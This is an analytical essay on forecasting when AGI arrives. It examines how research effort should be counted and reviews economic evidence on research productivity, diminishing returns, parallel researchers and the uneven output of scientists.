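In Davidson's example, growth is 4.3% until 2100 and zero afterwards. Under log effort, there is then still a 41% chance that AGI has not arrived after 1.2 million years. If growth until 2100 is 12.9% instead, that chance falls only to 28%.

At 4.3% growth, the cumulative total in 2100 equals about 24 years of work at the final staffing level. The next doubling therefore takes 24 years, the one after that 48, and the tenth about 12,000. The 1.2 million years contain fewer than 16 doublings.

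Davidson regards the long tail as convenient, because some readers may think that counting trials in calendar years leaves too little probability for very long waits. The tail is long because the distribution sets no upper limit on difficulty. Anyone confident that a million years of sustained research would produce AGI, perhaps because human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, accepts such a limit and should use a distribution that ends there. This moves probability from the remote future to earlier doublings, though how much of it reaches the next few decades depends on the limit.

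### Objections to the trials themselves

Davidson sent the study to several academic reviewers, including the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) contrasts papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout, where readers have to search for them. For log effort, the assumption to look for is that equal percentage increases in effort have equal chances of success.

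According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, Hanson thinks that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that AI progress probably won't come in lumps large enough to produce human-level AI without much warning. If AGI required many such improvements, say twenty successive records in the search model, the chance of success per doubling would start near zero and climb towards one half. The first thousand draws would almost certainly not be enough, since they produce only 7.5 records on average. The chance would stay constant only if each new record had the same probability of being the last one needed.

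Davidson answers the objection that research isn't a series of identical trials in three ways, and discusses it further in a reply to Hájek and Strasser. One answer is to start the count later, once success has become possible. Davidson concedes that this is only a partial fix, because the real chance would rise gradually instead of jumping in a particular year. Another is to use models with several steps, which give similar forecasts only if nobody knows how many steps remain. If three independent requirements were known to be unmet after 64 years, even Laplace's rule would give only a 0.8% chance of meeting them all by 2036, compared with 20% for a single requirement.

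The remaining answer is to stop treating research as a series of trials and use the formula only to describe how much effort AGI might take. Davidson argues that other reasonable distributions with the same initial expectations would change the forecast by less than a factor of two, but admits that the argument is not conclusive. The central calendar-year forecast of 4.2% by 2036 rises to 5.2% if the forecaster learns nothing from failures, and to 5.3% if the probability is spread evenly over the years. Both variations change the shape of the distribution but keep the same unit. Switching the unit to log effort makes a larger difference, nearly doubling the forecast.

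## Long-run series of research effort and results

Raw effort is the right unit only if φ and λ are both 1, in which case a growing workforce should bring faster and faster percentage growth. Economists have checked this in fields where they can count both researchers and results over several decades. The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), covers computer chips, crops, medicine, American firms and the US economy as a whole. In nearly every case, research effort had risen a great deal and growth had not sped up to match. Their 2017 working paper of the same title sets out the method and the estimate for each case.

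### Turning spending into researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and decades later 4,000 researchers raise them at the same rate, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters.

Most records show how much firms and governments spent on research, not how many people they employed. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide spending by a typical graduate's pay, measured as the average income of American men with at least four years of college. A yearly budget of $10 billion when that income is $100,000 counts as 100,000 "effective researchers", even if part of the money went on equipment. Without this step, rising pay would look like rising effort, and research productivity would seem to fall even in an economy where a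 fixed number of researchers kept growth steady. Dividing by pay also gives less weight to less able researchers, provided they earn less.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a trend called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues measured the effort behind it by adding up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. By 2014 this spending paid for 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971. They treat growth in chip density as a constant 35% a year, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The fall ranges from eightfold under their narrowest measure of whose research counts to 26-fold under their broadest.

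Average American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, or about fivefold if work on pesticides and other crop protection is included. Cotton is the one exception to falling research productivity, because research on it, with crop protection included, rose only 1.7-fold while yield growth sped up.

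Drug companies' research spending, adjusted for pay, rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of publications about clinical trials. Each publication was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. Between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, the productivity of cancer research rose. In some fields, ideas may get easier to find before they get harder, which is a reason for caution in applying any of these estimates to a young field.

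Each of these technologies might run into diminishing returns while new ones replace it. The figures for the whole US economy allow for this, since they include growth from new technologies. Research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, the same rate Davidson took as typical of research. Productivity growth meanwhile slowed by a little less than half, so research productivity fell 41-fold. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

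The last set of data covers firms listed on the American stock market. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average, and fewer than 5% of firms had roughly constant productivity. This evidence is weaker because the measures of success are growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker, all of which depend on many things besides research.

| Case | Rise in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | β | φ (if λ = 1) |
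|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 | −6.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 23-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 | −5.3 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 7.3-fold | −4.4% | 3.8 | −2.8 |
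| Cotton, seed research only | 11-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 | −5.8 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 2.0-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 | −2.7 |
| Firms' sales, over three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Firms' market value | 3.1-fold | −9.2% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Firms' employment | 4.0-fold | −14.5% | 1.8 | −0.8 |
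| Firms' sales per worker | 1.6-fold | −4.5% | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Bloom and colleagues report β, which is 1 − φ. They give no value for medicine, where they measured results in new drugs and years of life instead of percentages.

### What β implies for the next doubling

β is the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% rise in technology. For chips, productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35% a year, and 7/35 is 0.2. For the US economy, productivity fell by just over 5% a year while technology grew by only about 1.5% a year, which makes β more than 3. Research productivity therefore fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chip research has much the milder diminishing returns. It fell faster because chip technology advanced so much further.

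If λ is 1, each doubling of the level of technology multiplies the cumulative effort required by 2^β. With the economy's β of 3.4, cumulative researcher-years have to rise 10.6-fold for each doubling. With the chip industry's β of 0.2, they have to rise by only 15%, but chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so these increases compound to 18-fold.

Over four decades, a φ of 0.8 was too far from 1 for counting researcher-years to be a fair approximation. If φ and λ had both been 1, 18 times as many researchers would have made density grow 18 times as fast, and by 2014 it would have been doubling every six weeks.

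Log effort fits both cases. Each doubling of cumulative effort raises technology by about 23% in the US economy and 32-fold in chips.

### Is the fall an artefact of percentages?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the chip result depends entirely on what counts as an idea. The industry was adding transistors to each chip about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. From the same data, each researcher became 64,000 times as productive over that period if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but 18 times less productive if an idea adds a fixed percentage.

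Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues define the output of ideas differently in different cases. The medical estimates count years of life, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a fixed amount each decade. Crop yields have also risen by roughly fixed amounts, but the estimates for crops use percentages. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if medical progress is measured in percentages, research productivity fell 1.9-fold. If life expectancy instead rises with the logarithm of the number of ideas, productivity rose 1.2-fold. They argue that choosing the definition to fit the historical trend makes the output of ideas look constant whatever the pace of progress, so productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

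Bloom and his co-authors wrote a reply, which Guzey and colleagues print as an appendix to their essay. Bloom and his co-authors had already conceded part of the point in their 2017 working paper, where they call their definition of an idea a convenience and suggest that a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on that paper, similarly asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. The figures themselves are less disputed. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate, Clancy finds "considerable consensus about what the data show".

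The growth equation shows how both chip calculations can be right. If λ is 1, the absolute amount that each researcher adds to technology is proportional to A^φ, and the percentage is proportional to A^(φ−1). When φ is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more in absolute terms as technology advances, but a smaller percentage. For chips, φ is 0.79 before rounding, and 1.16 million raised to that power is about 64,000, which matches the increase that Guzey and colleagues calculated.

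Research productivity in crops fell whether gains are measured in bushels or in percentages. If corn yields rose by the same number of bushels each year while seed research rose 23-fold, each researcher was adding a twenty-third as many bushels as before. Measured in percentages, productivity fell 52-fold.

Whether ideas in chips are "harder to find" thus depends partly on what the phrase means, but the case against counting researcher-years doesn't rest on that definition. If equal percentage gains in technology have equal chances of producing AGI, counting researcher-years works only if each researcher keeps adding the same percentage, and in chips the percentage gain per researcher fell sharply.

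The choice of scale matters more if equal absolute gains in technology have equal chances of producing AGI. Each doubling of effort would then count 32 times as much as the one before if AI resembles chips, but only 23% more if it resembles the whole economy. We would need measurements of AI to tell which it resembles.

Guzey and colleagues also doubt that case studies of single technologies reveal much about research in general. An economist a century or two ago might have studied mechanical gears or vacuum tubes and missed the inventions that replaced them. This objection has some force for AGI, because researchers pursuing a broad goal can abandon one approach for another. A series confined to one approach may therefore exaggerate how fast the goal gets harder. Bloom and colleagues answer this with the economy-wide figures, but Guzey and colleagues reject those too, because they consider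 output per unit of labour and capital a terrible measure of innovation.

### Patents per dollar of research

Another way to test whether ideas are getting harder to find is to count patents, which are closer to ideas than growth is. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) links American patents to Census Bureau records of private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. In these data, as in the earlier ones, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But the records were detailed enough for the researchers to study separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

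They found no general decline in how many patents research produces. By the mid-2010s, firms were getting about one and a half times as many patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar as in the late 1970s. When a firm raised its accumulated research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.5% in the early years and almost 5% in the late ones. The disagreement with earlier work comes partly from which firms the data include. Among publicly listed firms, patents per dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start, but these firms' share of American patents was shrinking.

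Fort and colleagues adjust spending for consumer prices instead of researchers' pay, but this can't explain the rise in patents per unit of research effort. If graduate pay grew faster than prices, dividing spending by pay would make effort grow more slowly, and patents per unit of effort would rise even more.

Patents are only a partial record of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, patent offices change their practices, and one patent may matter far more than another. To allow for differences in importance, Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged around the personal computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended above their starting level.

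The results are mixed. After accounting for each firm's research, Fort and colleagues found a clear long-run decline in average patenting in only two of 18 statistical models, but one of those two was the most direct test, which relates ordinary patents to research spending. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity and notes that they don't rise and fall together. For example, publications per researcher have risen sharply without a similar gain in novelty.

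### How both findings could hold

Research spending tripled and patents per dollar rose by half, so firms produced roughly four and a half times as many patents a year. Because sales per worker grew no faster, each patent is now associated with much less growth across the economy.

Fort and colleagues don't attribute this to worse patents. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's patent stock went with 1.2 points of extra growth in sales per worker between 1977 and 1982, and 3.7 points between 2012 and 2017. Instead, the part of growth that patents don't account for weakened. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas, perhaps because very large firms can keep competitors out.

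Asterisk, a magazine that covered an earlier version of the study, blames markets that no longer shift enough business to the most productive firms. In its example, farmers don't buy better seeds, so average yields stagnate even though research is going well. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, find sharply rising returns to research within American manufacturing firms since 1976, along with faster obsolescence and more intense technological rivalry. A firm can gain a lot from research even when much of the gain is taken from rivals or lasts only a few years.

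AGI forecasts are about when researchers will build AGI, and slow adoption of other inventions has little bearing on that. If Fort and colleagues are right, the φ of −2.4 for the US economy partly reflects weak markets and makes research look harder than it is. The same problem affects the estimates from firms' sales and may affect those from crop yields. Weak markets are a much less convincing explanation for the chip estimates, where the measure of progress is what engineers managed to fit on a chip.

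The patent record doesn't support counting raw effort either. Suppose technology is the stock of patented ideas and λ is 1. If φ were 0, patents per researcher would stay constant as the stock grew, and if φ were 1, they would rise in proportion to it. If the stock tripled while patents per unit of research rose one and a half times, φ would be about 0.4, which is far above the estimate for the US economy but still well below 1.

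A steady relationship between patent growth and sales growth is also compatible with diminishing returns. Both growth rates are percentages, and a firm needs more new patents each year to keep its stock of patents growing at the same percentage rate.

### Many pairs of λ and φ fit the same series

All of these values of φ assume that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues give several reasons for this assumption. Dividing by pay already allows for hiring less able people, duplication may matter less when a workforce grows gradually, and economists don't agree on any other value. When they repeated their calculations with λ at 0.75, research productivity still fell in almost every case, including by 5.1% a year in chips and 4.1% a year in the US economy.

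But their data can't show what λ is. When a workforce and a technology both grow steadily, the ratio of their growth rates gives only λ/(1 − φ), the return to research. For chips, this is about 5. A λ of 1 with a φ of 0.8 gives that return, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a φ of 0.9. For the US economy, the φ estimate of −2.4, with λ at 1, implies a return of 0.29. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, 0.75 for λ and −1.4 for φ, give 0.31. Over a long period of steady growth, these two pairs of values lead to almost the same prediction, though they look like very different views of how research works.

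If λ is 0, steady growth in chip density means that φ is exactly 1. Those are the values that justify counting calendar years, and they fit the chip series as well as the values that justify log effort. (In the US economy, growth itself slowed, so even with λ at 0, φ would be only about 0.5.)

A low λ is possible, although nobody in this debate proposes that having 18 times as many chip researchers added nothing. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) offers one mechanism. In its model, researchers divide their time between making discoveries and learning about other people's. The more researchers there are, the faster knowledge advances and the more time each of them has to spend keeping up. Output per researcher therefore falls as the community grows, even if discoveries are no harder to make. The paper also cites a study by Chu and Evans, which found slower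 progress per person in fields with more researchers, even among equally mature fields.

The long-run series are therefore strong evidence against φ = 1 if extra researchers help appreciably, and they rule out raw effort, which requires both φ = 1 and λ = 1. They don't settle how far the remaining units should move towards calendar time, because the number of researchers, the level of technology and the date all rose together. Separating their effects requires comparing fields that had made similar progress with different numbers of researchers, or studying cases where the number changed abruptly.

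## Estimates of what additional parallel researchers add

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) calculated in *Estimating Idea Production* how little long-run US economic data reveal about λ. In the data Bloom and colleagues used, the level of technology and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. A correlation of ρ between two causes reduces the effective sample for separating their effects to about 1 − ρ² of its size, so the 67 yearly observations here are equivalent to about 3.

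Erdil and colleagues fitted both exponents, λ and φ. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, so the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to almost 3 and includes every value proposed in this debate. They estimated the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, after excluding fits in which more researchers slowed progress. They couldn't reject a λ of zero. In their view, anyone who thinks a growing research workforce drove American productivity growth must believe it for reasons outside these data.

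Most such reasons show only that λ is above zero, but a forecaster needs to know whether it is nearer 0.2 or 0.9. Researchers can estimate λ by comparing countries, regions or firms, or by studying sudden changes in funding or staffing. Technology barely advances in the few months after a sudden change, so φ has almost no effect on the result. If a field's staff doubles and its progress speeds up by half, λ is log 1.5 / log 2, or about 0.58.

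### An average of 0.2

Economists have made many estimates of λ by comparing countries, regions and firms. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines these estimates in a meta-regression, which averages them and relates the differences between them to differences in method. The average λ was about 0.2, which means that ten times as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast.

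The literature that Sequeira and Neves cite includes comparisons of patenting across rich and emerging economies, studies of European and Spanish regions, work on individual firms, and international series covering two centuries. A typical study regresses the number of new patents, or productivity growth, on current research effort and the existing stock of knowledge. With all variables in logarithms, the coefficient on effort estimates λ and the coefficient on the stock estimates φ.

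The 0.2 is an average of very different results. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, in which journals or researchers favour certain results, usually coefficients clearly different from zero. If that happened here, small estimates of λ are missing from the literature and the published ones are too high on average.

Other problems lower the estimates. Sequeira and Neves found higher values of λ in studies that measured effort by the number of research workers, probably because each extra dollar of research funding buys less research. If a government raises its research budget by 10% and half of the increase goes to higher pay for the same people, a regression on spending will show half the effect that a regression on staff would. The estimates based on staff are the relevant ones for a forecaster counting researcher-years.

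They also found higher values in studies that used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes research effort but has no other connection with the results, such as an accident of budget rules. Economists use instruments partly because errors in measuring a cause make its effect look smaller. If half of the variation in recorded research staff is random error, because countries define "researcher" differently or firms relabel their engineers for tax purposes, an ordinary regression will find a λ of 0.2 when the true value is 0.4. A good instrument corrects this bias. It can also correct the upward bias that arises when promising fields attract more researchers, so the higher estimates suggest that measurement error was the larger problem.

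Estimates were also higher when economists allowed for international links such as trade, and lower when they included only rich countries. The lower estimates for rich countries weaken the case for treating 0.2 as a minimum, because those countries do most of the research at the technological frontier. Researchers in poorer countries can make quick gains by adapting existing discoveries.

National comparisons also miss effects that cross borders. If a country hires more researchers and they beat foreign rivals to a patent by a week, the national count rises by one but world technology hardly changes. The count also leaves out any gains from foreign firms building on the patent. An AGI forecast needs the λ of the whole field worldwide, which a national regression could overestimate or underestimate.

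The same two economists, Neves and Sequeira, had earlier done a similar analysis for φ. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (2018) found an average just below 1, well above the 0.2 that the US record implies if λ is 0.2 and the return to research is 0.25. These figures may not conflict, because the value of φ depends on the scale used for technology, and a country's stock of patents can grow several times as fast as its productivity. Neves and Sequeira did find lower values when economists measured past knowledge by something other than the patent stock. λ doesn't change when one scale is a power of the other, so an estimate of λ from patents can, in principle, apply to productivity too.

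### The values that growth economists use

Growth economists usually assume values much higher than 0.2, such as Bloom and colleagues' 1 or MacAskill and Moorhouse's 0.75, but these assumptions can't be tested with long-run growth data.

In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1997) use "stepping on toes" to describe what happens when λ is below 1. Each research team is too small to affect the field as a whole, so it expects doubling its own effort to double its results. But across the economy, some of the additional effort duplicates work that others are doing. Jones and Williams also mention that λ could exceed 1 if researchers working at the same time help one another more than they hinder one another.

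Their main purpose was to reinterpret the many studies that estimate the rate of return on research by comparing how much industries spend on it with how fast their productivity grows. In a growing economy, they showed, the return that such a study finds should be approximately

r = λ · g / s

where

- r is the estimated rate of return;
- g is the growth rate of productivity;
- s is the share of output spent on research.

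Solving the formula for λ gives λ = r · s / g. The studies that Jones and Williams reviewed found an average return of about 28% when they counted only an industry's own research. Reasonable round figures for the postwar United States are productivity growth of 1.4% a year and research spending of 2.5% of output, which make λ 0.5. The individual estimates of the return, from 17% to 34%, give values of λ from 0.3 to 0.6.

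Some of the studies also counted research done by an industry's suppliers and found combined returns of 71% to 107%, which give a λ between 1.3 and 1.9 in the formula. Values that high are hard to believe, and may only reflect that industries with good opportunities both spend more on research and grow faster. The formula also assumes that the economy is growing steadily and that research accounts for all productivity growth. The calculation is rough, but it shows that the evidence on returns to research doesn't support a λ of 0.2.

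### Sudden changes in funding and staffing

A sudden change in funding or the number of researchers shows how much one more dollar or researcher adds. In the growth equation, that amount is λ times the average contribution. If a field makes ten discoveries per hundred researchers and λ is 0.2, one more researcher adds 0.02 of a discovery instead of 0.1. To estimate λ from an experiment, we therefore need both the marginal and the average contribution.

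Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, measured how additional funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, affected patenting by private firms. Quirks in the NIH's rules for reviewing applications sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. They used these differences to isolate the effect of funding, and linked individual grants to later patents. An extra $10 million produced a net increase of 2.3 patents, or one for every $4.3 million.

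That figure measures additional output, including work by firms that received no grant. But it is a number of patents per dollar, so estimating λ requires dividing it by the average number of patents per dollar. λ would be 1 if NIH funding had led to 2.3 patents per $10 million on average, and 0.5 if the average were 4.6. The average is itself hard to define, because a patent usually depends on decades of earlier research as well as the latest grant.

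Tracing results back to the research that produced them also misses some results. Slides on Myers and Lanahan (2022), *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly-Funded R&D*, describe a study of US Department of Energy research grants to small firms, worth between $150,000 and $1 million each. Following patent citations would have missed about half of the benefits to other inventors. Such omissions make additional research look less productive than it is.

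Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, asked how far money can change what scientists work on. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for proposals on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. Myers compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers and moved their work closer to the chosen topic. Myers reports in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019) that both effects faded after four or five years.

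Scientists were reluctant to change direction. Myers estimated that a typical scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change direction by 30%, measured by how much a new project differs from earlier work. That is far more than any common NIH grant provides. Similarity to past work mattered much more than the amount of money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

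Most of this concerns redirected effort, so it is weak evidence on whether science as a whole produced more. The winners' additional papers don't show that it did, because the losers might have written as many with the same money. Redirected effort still matters for a forecast about one goal, though, since a physicist who moves into AI adds to the number of people working towards AGI even though physics loses a researcher. Myers adds that a sudden increase in a field's budget may bring in few new people at first, and that those who come may leave when the money runs out. If so, a forecaster who infers researcher-years from spending will count too many of them in a boom. However, Myers also found that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost.

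After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) reports that Americans whose specialities overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive, and that some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly filled the gap, and total output did not increase much.

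Taken at face value, this implies a λ near zero. But universities had created few new posts for the arrivals, so much of the effect was probably one mathematician replacing another. If the number of active mathematicians barely rose, the episode can't show what a larger number would have achieved. It is better evidence that a fixed supply of jobs can waste an influx of talent, which matters less in a field where employers are creating jobs as fast as they can fill them.

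Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that studies of single programmes may not be typical of public research in general. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) took a broader approach in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They classified every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five major US federal agencies, then tracked innovation and productivity afterwards. Increases in non-defence research funding raised business productivity in the long run, with an implied return of 140% to 210%.

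The estimate uses the productivity of the whole business sector, so it accounts for benefits to firms that received no funding and for any private research that the public money displaced. A return that high is hard to reconcile with the idea that additional research is mostly duplication. But it isn't an estimate of λ, because Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the response of output to accumulated government research, and that response also depends on φ. A programme can also return many times its cost even when each new dollar achieves much less than the average one.

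### Evidence of duplication

If λ is below 1 because researchers repeat one another's work, we should be able to observe the duplication. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the early 1960s that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and the rest had more.

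A second team can be useful even if it only repeats a discovery. Suppose two teams work separately on a problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it in any year. One team alone would take ten years on average, while the two together would take an average of 5.3 years to produce the first solution. The second team therefore nearly halves the expected wait, even if the other team turns out to finish first. λ depends on whether the teams are trying different things before anyone succeeds.

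In that example, the two teams would reach the solution in the same year only about 5% of the time. If near-ties are much more common than that, something other than luck must be determining when people succeed. Merton's explanation was that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist. If Merton is right, additional researchers shorten only the time between that point and the discovery, so λ for a single discovery could be low. They may still help if some of them are producing the necessary knowledge and tools. But a list of multiple discoveries can't show how common near-ties are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made.

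Hill and Stein (2025) avoided this problem in *Race to the Bottom* by studying structural biology, which has unusually complete records. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Proteins that looked more important beforehand attracted more competition, and teams finished those structures faster but at lower quality. The effects were weaker among scientists whose jobs put less emphasis on publishing first.

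Competition brought the first result sooner, and an AGI forecast is about when the first result arrives, but part of the gain came from less careful work. If later researchers need an accurate structure, someone has to determine it again. The records still don't give a value for λ, because finishing one protein structure faster may leave another protein unstudied.

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) looked for congestion in scientists' attention by analysing 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to already highly cited papers, and the list of most-cited papers changed less. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 5.7% when it published about 100,000.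 New papers in large fields were also less likely to become highly cited or to displace earlier work.

Chu and Evans suggest that readers faced with too many papers fall back on the ones everybody knows, so good new ideas never get enough attention to catch on. If that is right, researchers can slow one another down without duplicating work, which is a plausible reason for λ to be low in academic fields. But citation patterns are an indirect measure of progress. A stable list of famous papers might mean that a field has stalled, or that its members agree on what to cite in an introduction. The number of papers is also a poor proxy for the number of researchers, since researchers can divide the same work into more papers. And an idea that improves a product may spread through a company without anyone citing it.

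### What each value implies for the unit

The table shows how much faster progress becomes when a field has more researchers and the level of technology is the same.

| λ | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 100 times | Researchers needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 32 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 4 times as many |
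| 0.75 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 32 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Twice as many |

Counting calendar years is exactly right only if λ is 0, and counting researcher-years only if λ is 1 (with φ at 1 in both cases). For values of λ in between, both units give a year of work the wrong weight. If a field's workforce has grown tenfold and λ is 0.2, a year of work now should count 1.6 times as much as a year at the old size. Counting calendar years underweights it by a factor of 1.6, and counting researcher-years overweights it by a factor of 6.3. If λ is 0.75, counting calendar years underweights it by a factor of 5.6, and counting researcher-years overweights it by a factor of 1.8. The two errors are the same size when λ is 0.5.

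The evidence falls on both sides of that line. The meta-regression average supports counting in close to calendar time, but measurement error and the use of spending as a proxy for staff have probably pulled it down. The returns that Jones and Williams reviewed suggest a λ of about 0.5 for an industry's own research, and a higher value when its suppliers' research is included. None of these estimates gives much support to a λ of 0, and the signs of congestion make a λ of 1 doubtful too. A range of 0.2 to 0.75 seems reasonable for ordinary research, though none of these studies measured AI research.

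That range is wide enough that how a forecaster handles it affects the result. With equal weight on λ values of 0.2 and 0.75, a tenfold increase in researchers speeds up progress by 3.6 times on average, compared with 3.0 times at the midpoint of 0.475. For a thousandfold increase, the average is 91 times and the midpoint gives 27. It is therefore better to make a separate forecast for each plausible λ and average the resulting probabilities than to use a single compromise value.

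## The uneven output of researchers and how to weight it

A count of researcher-years gives everyone the same weight, although a few researchers produce far more than the rest. This inequality alone doesn't make the count misleading. If 5% of a field's researchers do half of its useful work, and they stay at 5% as the field grows, doubling the headcount still doubles the useful work. The count becomes misleading when the mix of researchers changes, most obviously when a field hires so fast that the newcomers are weaker than its existing researchers.

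### Papers per author

In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka published the first well-known measurement of how unevenly researchers publish. He counted the entries for each name beginning with A or B in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, crediting joint papers only to the senior author (*Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, 2016). The number of authors with n papers was about 1/n² times the number with one paper. If that rule held exactly, about 608 of every 1,000 authors would write one paper, 152 would write two and 68 would write three. If nobody wrote more than 100, the 5% of authors with more than ten papers would produce 44% of the total.

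The distribution of output varies across other fields. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) reviews earlier tests, including one that found that dentistry follows the 1/n² rule and another that found that library science is closer to 1/n⁴, which would mean that 92% of authors write only one paper.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1963 that half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors, a rule that *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) describes as following from Lotka's law. In a field of 100 authors, ten would write half the papers, and in a field of 10,000, a hundred would, or 1%. Price's rule describes how papers are divided among authors and doesn't determine the total. If the average per author stays the same, a hundred times as many authors write a hundred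 times as many papers. The rule therefore doesn't imply that useful effort grows only as the square root of headcount, which would make λ 0.5.

William Shockley studied the staff of research laboratories in 1957 and found that their output was roughly lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) discusses similar data, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small group wrote a large share of the papers.

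Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes several abilities, whose effects multiply. Modest differences in ability can therefore produce large differences in output. The blog essay *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists the eight abilities he named, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. Someone 50% better than average at all eight would publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much, while someone hopeless at any one of them would publish almost nothing.

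Differences in researchers' output can also come from early luck, if one success brings the money and colleagues that make the next more likely. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. Aguinis and co-authors (2015) linked it to very unequal output in 229 datasets from many occupations, including research.

### Luck, ability and citations

Papers also differ in importance, which researchers usually measure by citations. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues modeled the impact of each paper as p × Q, where p is luck, drawn afresh for every paper, and Q is a personal factor that stays constant throughout a scientist's career. According to *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), this model reproduces how impact was spread across about 2,900 careers in physics.

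*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) extended the model to other creative careers and found that a person's biggest hit is equally likely to be any of their works, as it would be if each were a random draw from the same pool. One person's papers therefore look like a series of identical trials, though one person's trials may be much more promising than another's.

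Researchers could differ most in their chance of making rare breakthroughs. In Kortum's search model, where the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution with exponent θ, making all of someone's ideas Q times as good multiplies their chance of beating a very high standard by Q^θ. With θ at 2.4, a researcher whose ideas are twice as good is 5.3 times as likely to beat that standard. Weights based on average quality would then understate how much the best researchers matter to a forecast of AGI.

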